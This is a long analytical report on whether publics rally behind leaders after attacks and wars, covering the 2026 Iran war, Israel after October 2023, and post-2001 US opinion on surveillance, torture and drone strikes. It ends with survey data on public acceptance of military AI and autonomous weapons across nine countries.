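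The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Some voters near an attack do rally under some governments, by a few points. The Spanish effect is a little more than half of Godefroidt's average when measured on her scale, and it comes from one country over less than two decades. Neither study supports expecting a whole nation to rally behind its leader after an attack.

### How fast rallies fade

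Researchers find little decline in rallies over the first few weeks. Nägel and colleagues estimated effects of about the same size whether they counted interviews from the first 14 days after an attack or the first 35. For Spain, *Appendix for “Voters rally around the incumbent”*, by Falcó-Gimeno, Muñoz and Pannico, reports a gain of three points among people interviewed within three days of an attack, five points within ten days and three points within thirty. These comparisons are a weak test of fading, however, because the longer periods include the interviews from the shorter ones.

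Election results cover a longer period. In their 2022 article, Falcó-Gimeno and colleagues combined data on 223 deadly attacks in Spain with the results of nine general elections in some 7,500 municipalities. They expected that after an attack voters might unite behind the government but also blame it for failing to protect them. Blame was stronger overall, and the governing party did worse in places closer to an attack. But attacks in roughly the last year before an election helped the government, while earlier ones hurt it, as one would expect if the rally fades faster than the blame.

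A small model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an attack produces a rally worth six points, which halves every four months, and blame worth two points, which halves every two years. After *t* months, the net effect on the government's support is

net effect = 6 × (1/2)^(t/4) − 2 × (1/2)^(t/24)

After a terrorist attack, the government is four points up at first and about one point up after four months. By the eighth month the positive and negative effects cancel out, and after a year the government is 0.7 points worse off than if the attack had not happened. Whether a poll shows that terrorism helps the government therefore depends on when it is taken.

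One reason for the rally to fade first is that the emotions behind it don't last. After the attack in Berlin, sadness, fear and anger were higher than usual for no more than three days, according to a study by Nussio that Falcó-Gimeno and colleagues cite. Opposition parties also soon have strong reasons to start criticizing the government again, which fits Hetherington and Nelson's explanation of how long Bush's rally lasted.

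Casualties can also shorten a rally, especially when they affect people personally. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, a review of research on conflict between groups, notes that attacks increase support for military action but that casualties reduce it over time. People react mainly to deaths from their own area, which may be why telling Americans the national death toll in Iraq made no detectable difference in Berinsky's experiment. The effect of casualties also depends on how long the war has lasted. In a ten-country study by Kuijpers, also cited in *Double-Edged Bullets*, military casualties made governing parties more popular during the first year of a conflict but less popular in interventions that had begun more than four years earlier.

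Russia's mobilization suddenly made men who had watched the war on television wonder whether they would be sent to fight. Elinder and colleagues found that the announcement lowered support for Putin and worsened the public mood, both of which had improved with the invasion. The damage disappeared once the mobilization was over. A rally can evidently survive an unpopular measure, at least in a country where the government has silenced most of its critics.

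A continuing threat can keep a rally going for much longer, as it apparently did for Zelensky in Ukraine, but it does not always do so. The coronavirus pandemic, which also raised trust in many governments, had a shorter effect in Britain. *Social Cohesion and COVID-19*, a review of research on the pandemic, describes a British Academy report which found that the country's early sense of unity had ended by September 2020, when almost all the indicators were back at their earlier levels. The virus was still spreading at the time.

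Nobody can yet predict how long a rally will last. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* calls the duration of the pandemic rallies "poorly understood", and so is that of wartime rallies, because most surveys end within a few weeks of the event. But new rules for autonomous weapons would probably stay in force for years. In most of the cases described here, a government that introduced them in the first week of a rally would have to defend them long after the rally ended.

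## Why Americans did not rally during the Iran war of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran from the air and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. No rally followed, even though the attack met all of Mueller's conditions for one and began the kind of full-scale war that had consistently produced large rallies in Baker and Oneal's data.

### The polls from February to November

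Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, reviewed American polls from the first two months of the war. In the *New York Times* average they used, Trump's approval was 41 percent just before the attack and 39 percent by April 7, when news came of a two-week ceasefire. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the average had already slipped from about 44 percent in September to 41 in February. At that pace, roughly half a point a month, it would have fallen a little under one point by the ceasefire. The war may have lowered his approval by a point or so at first, or not at all, but it clearly didn't raise it. Morning Consult's polls, as CFR reports, likewise showed no improvement after the attack in his overall approval or his approval on foreign policy.

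Support for the war declined after the first days. Fox News initially found an even split on "the current U.S. military action", while Marist found 44 percent in favour, CNN 41 and Quinnipiac 40. After the first week most polls put support in the 30s, and by April 20 YouGov had it at 31 percent. The 19-point gap between the Fox News and YouGov figures does not measure the decline, because the two firms asked different questions. Ramsay and Gallagher point out that YouGov was the only firm whose regular question used the word "war", which attracted the least support of any wording. Comparisons within one firm's polls show smaller declines, such as from 38 to 35 percent in two Ipsos polls in March.

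YouGov also asked about Iran before the attack, although its wording changed. These are its results in percent:

| Interviews in 2026 | Subject of the question | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 16–19 | Military action in Iran | 33 | 49 | 18 |
| February 20–23 | Using force to attack Iran | 27 | 49 | 24 |
| April 3–6 | The war with Iran | 34 | 53 | 13 |
| April 17–20 | The war with Iran | 31 | 58 | 11 |

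More people supported the war in April than had supported an attack in YouGov's poll the week before it began. But between that poll and YouGov's late April poll, the share of people who were unsure fell by 13 points and opposition rose by nine. In the late April poll, 89 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of independents and 20 percent of Republicans opposed the war.

Ramsay and Gallagher also looked for a rally that the standard questions might have missed, and found very little evidence of one. The most favourable result came from a Quinnipiac poll, in which 48 percent thought the killing of Khamenei and other Iranian leaders was justified and 43 percent did not. Particular military measures were no more popular than the war itself. In an AP-NORC poll in March, 33 percent favoured air strikes on military targets and 12 percent favoured sending ground troops.

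Diplomacy did not help Trump either. In June, just after a new deal was signed, AP (2026) reported that 65 percent disapproved of his handling of Iran. The fighting soon resumed. The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* reported a late-July Reuters/Ipsos poll in which support for the war had fallen to one in three, although Trump's approval had risen three points in a month, to 37 percent. In Quinnipiac's July polling, 30 percent supported the war and 60 percent opposed it. Navigator Research's *Six Months into the War with Iran, Opposition Hits a New High* (2026) reported that opposition reached 54 percent in August, the highest yet in the progressive group's tracking polls.

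Lange (2026) reported in *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war* that by November, 71 percent of Americans, including 51 percent of Republicans, wanted Congress to pass legislation ending the war. A person can think it was right to start a war and still want it to stop, so wanting the war to end is not the same as opposing it. In YouGov's July poll, 63 percent of Republicans called the war the right decision, yet about half wanted a deal to end it as soon as possible.

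Lange's poll followed midterm elections in which the Democrats won their largest majorities in both houses since at least 2008. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) lists the war among the issues that cost the Republicans control. Opposition to the war therefore comes close to public resistance in the strict sense, because a majority opposed it for months and that opposition probably affected votes. But voters were also angry about the cost of living, and nobody can say how many seats would have changed hands without the war.

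### Testing the explanations

Party polarization is the obvious explanation. Most of any rally has to come from outside the president's party, and few of Trump's opponents were willing to give him credit for anything. *The myth of rally round the flag* (Cassier, 2026) describes a May poll in which 90 percent of Democrats disapproved of his handling of the war and 73 percent of Republicans approved. People's views of the war also seem to have been similar to their views of Trump. In a March YouGov survey, 35 percent favoured the military action, 34 percent thought it the right decision and 36 percent approved of Trump's handling of Iran.

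But polarization did not prevent many Democrats from supporting Trump's bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. A Reagan Institute survey later that year found that 60 percent of Americans and 39 percent of Democrats supported the strikes, according to FDD's *New Survey Reveals 60 Percent of Americans Approved of U.S. Strikes* (2025). In early April 2026, YouGov found that only 9 percent of Democrats favoured the war. The two surveys used different questions, and it is easier to approve of a limited operation that is already over, but the difference is too large for wording alone to explain. The 2025 strikes did not noticeably raise Trump's approval, so polarization may explain why he got no personal credit in either case, but it is a weaker explanation for the second war's unpopularity.

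Another difference from September 2001 is that Iran had not attacked the United States beforehand. Hurley, who teaches a seminar on war and public opinion at Georgetown University, argues that Americans support force more readily when they see it as self-defence. About 90 percent backed the war in Afghanistan in its early days. But a country can rally without being attacked first, as the United States did in the Gulf War of 1991 and again in the Iraq war, which about 70 percent backed in its early months.

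Before each of those wars, the president spent months making his case. Hurley notes that George H. W. Bush assembled a coalition and tried diplomacy first, and that his son's administration spent six months arguing for an invasion of Iraq. Trump's administration did neither, and when the bombing began it announced five aims, ranging from destroying Iran's missile programme to encouraging Iranians to overthrow their government. A week later Quinnipiac found that 62 percent of registered voters thought the administration had not clearly explained its reasons, while 35 percent thought it had.

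In early March, 54 percent of Americans told YouGov that the strikes had not surprised them. Many had expected a war but had not heard a convincing reason for it. Ramsay and Gallagher also write that majorities thought the United States had not exhausted diplomacy, but in the CNN poll they cite, 39 percent said the government had made too little diplomatic effort, 27 percent said it had made enough and 33 percent were unsure.

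People could complain that the war was poorly explained because they already opposed it, as well as the other way around. A Democrat who detests Trump is unlikely to call his reasoning clear, even if it is. But by late July, 69 percent of respondents said he had not clearly explained his goals, including four in ten Republicans. Dislike of Trump cannot account for many of those Republicans, and some of them must have supported the war anyway.

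Americans also doubted that the danger was urgent. Sixty-one percent told Fox News that Iran posed a real threat to national security, but 59 percent told Quinnipiac that it had not posed an imminent military threat. In a YouGov poll in January, before the war, 15 percent called the threat immediate and serious. In March, a quarter said that Iran had posed an immediate threat, which suggests that the administration's warnings persuaded few people, if any, that the danger was urgent.

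Gas prices rose too late to explain why Americans did not rally. A CNN poll that ended on the second day of the war already found that 60 percent disapproved of the decision to take military action. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil tankers, and gas rose from about $3 a gallon before the war to just over $4 by late July. The share of Americans who called the cost of gas a major source of stress rose from 27 percent in February to 40 percent in July, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026).

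Prices better explain what happened later. Lindsay (2026), in *Trump Says He's Not Watching the Clock on Iran—but Voters Are*, thinks that the supporters Trump lost in the spring were reacting more to the war's effect on the economy than to the war itself. In YouGov's early April poll, 65 percent of people who said local gas prices were going up a lot opposed the war, compared with 30 percent of those who said prices were not going up. But people who already opposed the war may have been quicker to notice rising prices, so the gap probably overstates the effect of prices.

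Republicans disagreed about the war, but too few dissented to make much difference to national support. In the first week, 85 percent of people who identified with Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement supported the air strikes, against 56 percent of other Republicans, according to Angus Reid USA's *Americans views on Iran war show mixed opinions on air strikes* (2026). In YouGov's July poll, about 26 percent of Republicans were non-MAGA. If Republicans make up 30 percent of adults, non-MAGA Republicans are about 8 percent of the public. If they had supported the strikes at the same rate as MAGA Republicans, national support would have been only about two points higher.

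The polls cannot separate the remaining explanations because they all applied from the first day of the war. Iran had not attacked, the administration had not campaigned for public support, few Americans believed a threat was imminent, and Trump's opponents already distrusted him. These conditions also affect one another. An Iranian attack would have made the threat obvious and left the administration with less to explain, while a more widely trusted president might have convinced people of a threat they could not see. Researchers could separate some of these causes with a survey experiment that randomly varied whether Iran had struck first and whether the president had asked Congress for approval.

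### What the war says about leaders' cues

Republicans largely stayed with the president, though it is less certain how many he persuaded. YouGov found that 58 percent of Republicans already favoured an attack in the week before the war and that 67 percent supported the war in early April, a gain of nine points. Brookings' *Most Americans say the Iran war is bad for America* (2026) reports a rise of 37 points, from 40 percent backing a possible war in early February to 77 percent backing it soon after it started. That would suggest a much stronger response to Trump's cue, but the two figures come from different polls.

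Two consecutive polls by YouGov (2026) allow a closer before-and-after comparison. Both asked about using force to overthrow Iran's leadership, and almost 90 percent of respondents to the second poll started it after the attack. Net support rose from +39 to +50 among Republicans but fell from −17 to −27 among independents and from −52 to −64 among Democrats. Republican opinion had moved further over Venezuela that January, when Republican support for overthrowing President Nicolás Maduro rose from 44 to 78 percent after American forces captured him. Republicans may have been following Trump, or they may have liked a quick success.

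Public opposition to the war is harder to attribute to leaders. Ramsay and Gallagher find that leading Democrats mostly demanded a vote in Congress, which was already a popular idea, and said little about how to reach a lasting ceasefire or what they would do about Iran if in power. In late April, only 33 percent of registered voters trusted the Democrats more on Iran, while 36 percent trusted Trump and the Republicans more and 24 percent trusted neither.

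The polls fit poorly with a theory in which people learn what to think about a war from elites alone. Opposition leaders had very little time to influence the 60 percent who disapproved in CNN's first poll. Many people had made up their minds even earlier, since 49 percent opposed an attack in both January and February. Independents have no party leaders to follow, yet 54 percent of them opposed an attack before it happened.

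Defenders of the theory can reply that voters can follow a cue without an alternative policy, as long as they know which side their leaders are on. Brookings' *The political consequences of the Iran war* (2026) describes the Democrats as nearly unanimous in opposing the war, and they repeatedly tried to end it using the War Powers Resolution, which limits a president's ability to fight without Congress. Trump's enthusiasm was also a cue, as Bush's was in Berinsky's account of the Iraq war. The sharp fall in Democratic support right after the attack on Iran fits that account well.

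Some of the war's critics were on the right, including the commentators Tucker Carlson and Megyn Kelly, whose audiences include many Trump supporters. People could also remember what politicians, including Trump, had said about earlier wars. He had called the wars in the Middle East stupid in 2015 and had promised in 2024 to keep the country out of long conflicts. Some voters who opposed the Iran war as soon as it began may have been applying a lesson they first heard from him.

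These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory very hard to refute. If a cue can come from a friendly leader, a hated one, a television host or a speech from 11 years ago, almost any pattern of opinion will fit the theory. A better test would be whether the gap between the parties in the first week was wider among politically aware people than among others, the pattern Berinsky found for Iraq. However, Ramsay and Gallagher do not break down the results by political awareness.

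Trump's influence also weakened among the less committed members of his own party. Between April and July, net support for the decision to go to war fell from +18 to −20 among non-MAGA Republicans, but only from +75 to +72 among MAGA Republicans. Trump defended the war throughout, so something else must have changed their minds, perhaps the fighting, the price of gasoline or other people's arguments.

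The simplest explanation is that Trump kept the support of most Republicans, while many other Americans already had their own reasons not to want another war in the Middle East. That would fit Kertzer and Zeitzoff's experiments.

### Israel after October 2023

After Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on October 7, 2023, and the government went to war in Gaza, most Israelis backed military action but not the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In a poll that the newspaper *Maariv* published on October 20, 65 percent supported a ground offensive. But 80 percent said Netanyahu should publicly accept responsibility for the failures that had allowed the attack, and fewer than three in ten preferred him to his rival Benny Gantz as prime minister. In late December the Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, found that 56 percent thought continuing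 the offensive was the best way to recover the hostages, but only 15 percent wanted Netanyahu to stay in office after the war.

Brody's theory would have predicted better ratings for Netanyahu than he received, because Gantz joined an emergency government within days of the attack, a kind of cross-party cue that Trump lacked. Gantz's decision may have helped unite Israelis behind the war, though most would probably have supported it anyway, but they still blamed the prime minister.

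Americans were more forgiving of George W. Bush after the attacks of September 2001 than Israelis were of Netanyahu after the Hamas attack of October 2023, perhaps because Bush had been president for less than eight months. Netanyahu had led Israel for most of the previous 14 years, had presented himself as the guardian of its security, and had spent much of 2023 in a bitter dispute over the powers of the courts. If Iran had struck first in 2026, more Americans would probably have supported the war. But Trump had been president for more than five years in total, so his opponents might have reacted more as Israelis did to Netanyahu than as Americans did to Bush.

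## Whether a rally extends to new wartime powers and weapons

In 2023 Israelis backed a war without rallying to their prime minister. Americans rallied to their president in September 2001, so the years that followed are a better test of whether approval of a leader carries over to the measures he calls necessary. Pollsters asked Americans about three measures George W. Bush's government took: it expanded surveillance while his approval was near 90 percent, and later tortured prisoners and killed suspected terrorists with drones.

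### Surveillance

Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, analysed a telephone survey from the winter after the September 11 attacks. Each question made respondents choose between a security measure and a civil liberty, with no middle position. According to Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), 84 percent of the 1,488 respondents were concerned about another attack, but 66 percent opposed government monitoring of phone calls and e-mails, and 77 percent opposed searching suspected terrorists without a warrant. Majorities accepted some other measures, including a national identity card (54 percent) and making it a crime to belong to a terrorist organization (71 percent).

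Bush's approval was still about 85 percent that winter. Even if the other 15 percent all opposed the monitoring, the remaining 51 points of opposition must have come from people who approved of him or had no opinion. So roughly half the country had rallied to the president but opposed a power his government was expanding.

Fear made people more willing to give up liberties, but Davis and Silver found that the effect depended on how much they trusted the government. The statistical model in Davis's *Negative Liberty* (Russell Sage Foundation, 2007) predicts that people who felt no threat and never trusted the federal government would take the pro-liberty side on 67 to 72 percent of the questions, compared with 46 to 50 percent for people who felt threatened and always trusted it. Among those with little trust, the most worried hardly differed from the least worried.

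A rally could therefore win acceptance for new powers by raising trust. The share of Americans who trusted the government most or all of the time rose from 30 percent in March 2001 to 65 percent after the attacks, then fell to 49 percent by December. Davis also reinterviewed some of his respondents in 2003 and 2004. Those who lost trust between the two interviews became more protective of civil liberties, while changes in fear of an attack made no detectable difference. This comparison covers only 275 people, too few to rule out a modest effect of fear.

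Much of the opposition to indefinite detention depended on its expected outcome. When Davis's interviewers asked opponents to suppose that detention would prevent further crimes, 43 percent moved towards accepting it. Supporters were about as movable, with 42 percent shifting the other way when asked to suppose that innocent people might spend a very long time locked up without charge. Opposition to racial profiling looks largely principled, since 70 percent of opponents kept their position when asked to suppose that people from certain ethnic backgrounds really were more likely to commit crimes.

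How much of the public mood after the attacks lasted depends on the survey question. Gallup's *Americans Still Say Liberties Should Trump Anti-Terrorism* and Heimlich's *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety* (2009) report steep falls in willingness to give up liberties. Support for investigating threats at the expense of privacy held up better, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013). AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021) provides a fourth series, and PBS NewsHour's *Democrats and Republicans are skeptical of U.S. espionage, AP-NORC poll says* (2023) gives a later reading.

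| Position respondents chose | Earliest reading (%) | Later reading (%) | Latest reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take all necessary steps against terrorism, even if they violate civil liberties | 47 (January 2002) | 33 (September 2002) | 30 (June 2015) |
| The average person must give up some civil liberties | 55 (autumn 2001) | 40 (January 2007) | 27 (2009) |
| Investigating threats matters more than not intruding on privacy | 79 (June 2002) | 65 (January 2006) | 62 (June 2013) |
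| Giving up rights and freedoms is sometimes necessary | nearly two-thirds (2011) | 54 (2021) | 48 (2023) |

Support for "all necessary steps" fell 14 points in eight months. Davis's book records earlier answers to the question about whether the average person would have to give up some liberties. In April 1995, the month of the Oklahoma City bombing, 53 percent of those with an opinion thought so, but only 32 percent did in March 1996 and April 1997. The share rose again in 2001 but had fallen back by 2009.

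Most of the support on the privacy question lasted, perhaps because investigating a threat sounds more modest than taking all necessary steps. The question also mentioned the FBI until 2003, and that change in wording may explain part of the later fall in support. Vague wording gets the most agreement. In a spring 2002 survey reported by Gallup, 78 percent were willing to give up "certain freedoms".

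People's views of laws and practices already in force were also steadier than their views of the abstract trade-off between liberty and security. In 2003, 62 percent of Davis's respondents expected the Patriot Act, the surveillance and policing law that Bush signed six weeks after the attacks, to make them safer, and a year later 58 percent still did. Over the same period, the share who expected it to reduce their liberties rose from 40 to 46 percent. In another Russell Sage Foundation study, Brooks and Manza tracked support for a range of counterterrorism policies between 2007 and 2010. Only support for airport security measures clearly changed, although the country had elected a president who criticized much of Bush's record. People may come to accept a power as normal once it has been in force for a few years.

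National support can also stay nearly level while it falls in one party and rises in the other. In January 2006, a few weeks after the press revealed that the National Security Agency was listening to calls without court approval, 75 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats found this acceptable. In June 2013, with Barack Obama in office, another leak showed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans under secret court orders. 52 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats found that acceptable. The national figure rose only from 51 to 56 percent.

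The two programmes differed, and some Democrats may have cared about the court orders. But the parties also swapped sides, though with smaller shifts, on a question Pew asked in the same words in 2002 and 2013, about whether the government should be able to monitor everyone's e-mail to prevent attacks. Republican support fell from 53 to 45 percent, while Democratic support rose from 41 to 53. A week after the first 2013 poll, Pew Research Center (2013) asked about the phone and internet programmes in different words and found that 48 percent approved and 47 percent disapproved.

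Neither leak seems to have reduced support for the programmes much at the time, but support fell later. *Americans warier of US government surveillance* (Tucker and Fingerhut, 2021) reports that support for reading foreigners' e-mails without a warrant fell from 47 percent in 2011 to 27 percent in 2021. By then Republicans were the more suspicious party, with 74 percent opposing warrantless monitoring of domestic calls, compared with 62 percent of Democrats (AP-NORC, *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows*, 2021).

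The Iran war of 2026 did not revive the earlier mood. A week into it, a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress (2026) found that 12 percent of likely voters wanted Congress to renew the warrantless surveillance powers known as Section 702 without reforms, and 37 percent wanted no renewal at all. The powers let agencies compel American companies to help monitor foreigners abroad, which also collects some Americans' messages. They lapsed on June 12 because Congress could not agree, according to EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026). Both groups campaign on privacy, and because the war produced no rally, it is weak evidence about whether a rally would raise support for such powers.

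### Torture

Gronke, Rejali and colleagues, in *U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009*, collected 32 polls and found no majority for torture in any of them until June 2009, five months after Bush left office. On average, 55 percent opposed torture and 41 percent favoured it. Many journalists and politicians had believed that most Americans supported torture during the Bush years, at least if it would stop an attack.

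In October 2001, with the rally at its height, Gallup asked whether people would be willing to have the government torture known terrorists who had details of future attacks on the United States. Forty-five percent were willing and 53 percent were not. Support was similar in a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, where 44 percent of marines and 41 percent of army soldiers thought torture was justified to save a comrade's life.

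It is less clear whether Gronke and colleagues are right that a majority always opposed torture. In two Fox News polls, from 2002 and 2003, opponents outnumbered supporters but made up only 47 and 44 percent of respondents. Several polls offered four answers, from "often" to "never" justified, and Gronke and colleagues count "rarely" as opposition. In April 2009, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Remains Divided Over Use of Torture* (2009), 22 percent chose "rarely" and 25 percent "never". Someone who thinks torture is rarely justified might accept it from a president who promised to use it only in emergencies. But when ABC News and the *Washington Post* offered only "acceptable in some cases" and "never acceptable" in May 2004, 63 percent chose "never".

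Pew repeated its question often enough to show the trend without changes of wording:

| Pew poll | Torture often or sometimes justified (%) | Rarely or never justified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | 43 | 53 |
| October 2005 | 46 | 49 |
| January 2007 | 43 | 54 |
| February 2008 | 48 | 50 |
| February 2009 | 44 | 51 |
| April 2009 | 49 | 47 |
| November 2009 | 54 | 41 |

Support for torture was no higher when Bush was fairly popular than when he was very unpopular, and it rose most after he left office. Obama banned torture in January 2009, and former vice president Dick Cheney publicly defended the harsh interrogations that spring. Gronke and colleagues suggest that torture became a symbol of toughness that distinguished Republicans from Democrats. In surveys they cite, the share of Republicans who thought a complete ban too restrictive rose from 30 percent in 2004 to 39 percent in 2009.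 But Republicans also became less willing to accept particular techniques, which suggests that some of them cared more about what torture symbolized than about its use.

Most Americans opposed the harsher interrogation methods, whatever the administration called them. A 2004 poll asked about a prisoner who very probably had information critical to stopping an attack. Even so, 81 percent opposed holding his head under water, while 65 percent favoured depriving him of sleep. In 2009, when Gallup asked only about "harsh interrogation", 55 percent approved.

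In a 2008 survey of 1,000 Americans, the strongest supporters of torture misjudged public opinion the most. The 15 percent who thought it was often justified believed that more than a third of the country agreed with them. If officials make the same mistake, they may announce a measure sincerely believing that the public supports it.

### Drone strikes

American drones began killing suspected terrorists in Yemen in 2002 and in Pakistan in 2004. For years the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that the programme existed. Ceccoli and Bing (2015), in *Explaining Divergent Attitudes Toward Lethal Drone Strikes*, note that after more than a decade no congressional committee had held hearings on targeted killings away from the battlefield. Pollsters first asked about the strikes in 2011, when they were already routine, and nearly two-thirds of Americans approved in the polls that followed.

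Republicans and Democrats rarely argued about drone strikes. Ceccoli and Bing suspect that Republicans did not want to praise Obama's foreign policy and that Democrats did not want to upset their own voters. In 2012 survey data, party and ideology explained little of the variation in support for the strikes. General attitudes to military action and national power, and cues from the government, explained more. The consensus held in the 2016 campaign, when Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump both pledged to continue the programme, according to Political Violence at a Glance.

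Sarah Kreps, a political scientist then at Cornell, suspected that polls overstated support for drone strikes. She explained on Good Authority that pollsters asked about killing "high-level terrorism suspects" or "suspected members of Al Qaeda", and so took for granted the government's account of who was being killed. In a 2014 article she reported an experiment in which some respondents read the usual kind of question, while others also read about doubts over whether the targets were combatants, harm to civilians, or the strikes' legal authorization. Support was about 52 percent with the usual wording and between 27 and 29 percent when the question raised doubts about who was a combatant or mentioned harm to civilians. Doubts about legal authorization made no significant difference.

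Law mattered more in an experiment that Kreps ran with Geoffrey Wallace in September 2013 and published in full in 2016. About 2,000 adults took part. Some read a defence of drone strikes by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, and others read criticism from the United Nations or Human Rights Watch. Kreps and Wallace report in OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes* that approval fell by six to eight points when the criticism was that strikes violated other countries' sovereignty or failed to protect civilians. Criticism that the strikes were ineffective lowered approval by about half as much. The Joint Chiefs' arguments had little effect, perhaps because most people had already heard the government's case.

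A warning about civilians therefore reduced support for the strikes by more than 20 points when it was part of the question, but by well under ten when it came from a named critic. Respondents tend to treat a pollster's description as fact, whereas they can discount the United Nations' opinion. Both effects are probably larger than those critics had outside the experiments. Human rights groups condemned the strikes for years, yet majorities continued to support them in standard polls. Because the two parties agreed, reporters had little domestic dissent to reflect in their coverage, and many Americans may not have heard the criticism.

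Kreps and Wallace left out casualties among a country's own troops, according to a critical reply on OpenGlobalRights. This is a serious gap, because one of the main attractions of drones is that their crews are out of danger. A respondent might accept some legal doubt about a drone strike if the alternative is sending soldiers.

### Why the three measures fared differently

Torture and drone strikes both began in secret, before any public debate, and almost all of the people they directly harmed were foreigners. Yet torture lacked majority support for most of a decade, while drone strikes had it in the first polls. Secrecy and foreign victims are therefore not enough to make a measure popular.

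| | Surveillance | Torture | Drone strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Americans learned of it | Congress passed some powers openly, and leaks exposed others | Leaks and photographs | News reports about a programme the CIA would not confirm |
| The parties | Close together in 2001, later swapped sides | Increasingly divided, above all in 2009 | Mostly in agreement |
| Who bore the direct cost | Citizens and foreigners | Mostly foreign prisoners | Mostly people in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia |
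| Public debate | Brief before the Patriot Act, after the leaks for secret programmes | After use had begun | Little, and years after use had begun |

The most obvious difference between torture and drones is whether the parties agreed, which fits the research on elite cues. But torture was also illegal already and had a terrible reputation, while drone strikes resemble the air strikes that Americans have watched on the news for decades. Three cases are too few to tell which difference mattered more. The wording experiments also don't show how much support for drones would have remained if a major party had spent a year talking about civilian deaths.

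The public may accept a new weapon more easily, as it did drones, if the weapon looks like a modest extension of an old one. Governments can also avoid attention altogether. Many of the new police powers after September 2001 came from executive orders or from rule changes "quietly announced" in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, according to the opening chapter of Davis's Russell Sage Foundation book. A president could change the rules on drone autonomy in the same way, but would give up any support that a public appeal might have brought.

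None of the three measures is a close match for greater AI autonomy. Surveillance affected citizens directly, so a voter could imagine an official reading her e-mails. Autonomous weapons used abroad would give most voters less reason to worry about themselves, which might weaken opposition. The comparison with drones, however, understates the likely opposition. The 60 percent or more who approved of drones were approving of killings that a human operator had decided on, and greater autonomy would remove that human decision. Al-Qaeda also had no comparable drones, whereas a government fighting a major power could argue that its opponent already had autonomous weapons.

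Bush did not ask the public to accept torture or drone strikes while his rally was at its height. The Patriot Act comes closer to an open wartime request, because he signed it in October 2001, when his approval was still near its peak. But Davis did not ask about the act in his first survey, that winter, and by the time he did, in 2003, much of the rally had faded.

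## What polls of 2025 and 2026 show about military AI

Pollsters have already asked Americans a good deal about military AI, whereas they did not ask about drone strikes until the strikes were routine. The survey in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers nine countries and several kinds of AI. American polls are narrower, but most were taken during a public quarrel between the Pentagon and an AI company, when voters could hear powerful people disagree about autonomous weapons.

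### Six uses in nine countries

The polling firm Ipsos interviewed 9,000 internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between January 28 and March 2, 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three involve no lethal force: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, AI identifies possible targets for air strikes, suggests attack options during combat, or runs a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

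The table gives average ratings for three of the uses. The last column shows how strongly people agreed, also from 1 to 7, that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

| Country | Analysing satellite images | Suggesting attack options | Destroying enemy units autonomously | Machines should never decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
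| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system came last in all nine countries, but most of its averages are not clearly negative. Jungherr and colleagues mistakenly give the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, when it is 4. They seem to use 4 elsewhere, because they describe the British average of 3.89 as below the midpoint. Measured against 4, British opinion leans slightly against the autonomous system, though the difference could be due to chance. German opinion leans slightly in favour, and the averages in Spain, China and Taiwan are well above 4.

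An average near 4 can also result from sharp disagreement. Many Americans thought the system quite appropriate and many thought it quite inappropriate. The standard deviation of their ratings was 1.97, close to the 2.0 expected if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven points. In Taiwan, the standard deviation was 1.37, and more people were close to the average of mild approval.

About 22 percent of American and 33 percent of French respondents did not rate the autonomous system, and "cannot assess" was one of the possible answers. People who opposed lethal autonomy on principle were more likely than others to rate none of the six uses, so the averages probably slightly overstate public acceptance.

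In the last two columns of the table, Americans agreed strongly that machines should never decide about life and death, yet gave a middling rating to a machine that destroys enemy units by itself. The wording may explain much of the difference, since a "defence system" that attacks "enemy units" does not sound like a machine choosing which people to kill. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that a defence system is a milder case than the offensive weapons at the centre of the ethical debate. Such weapons would probably have scored lower.

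### What separates supporters from opponents

Jungherr and colleagues also asked how people who accept military AI differ from those who don't. They compared several attitudes, including how much people expect AI to benefit society, how willing they are to use military force, and how strongly they oppose lethal autonomy on principle. They measured each attitude in standard deviations to make them comparable. Each coefficient is the difference in support, in points on the seven-point scale, between people who are one standard deviation apart on one attitude and alike on the others.

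| Attitude | Support for all six uses | Support for the autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AI is risky for society | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

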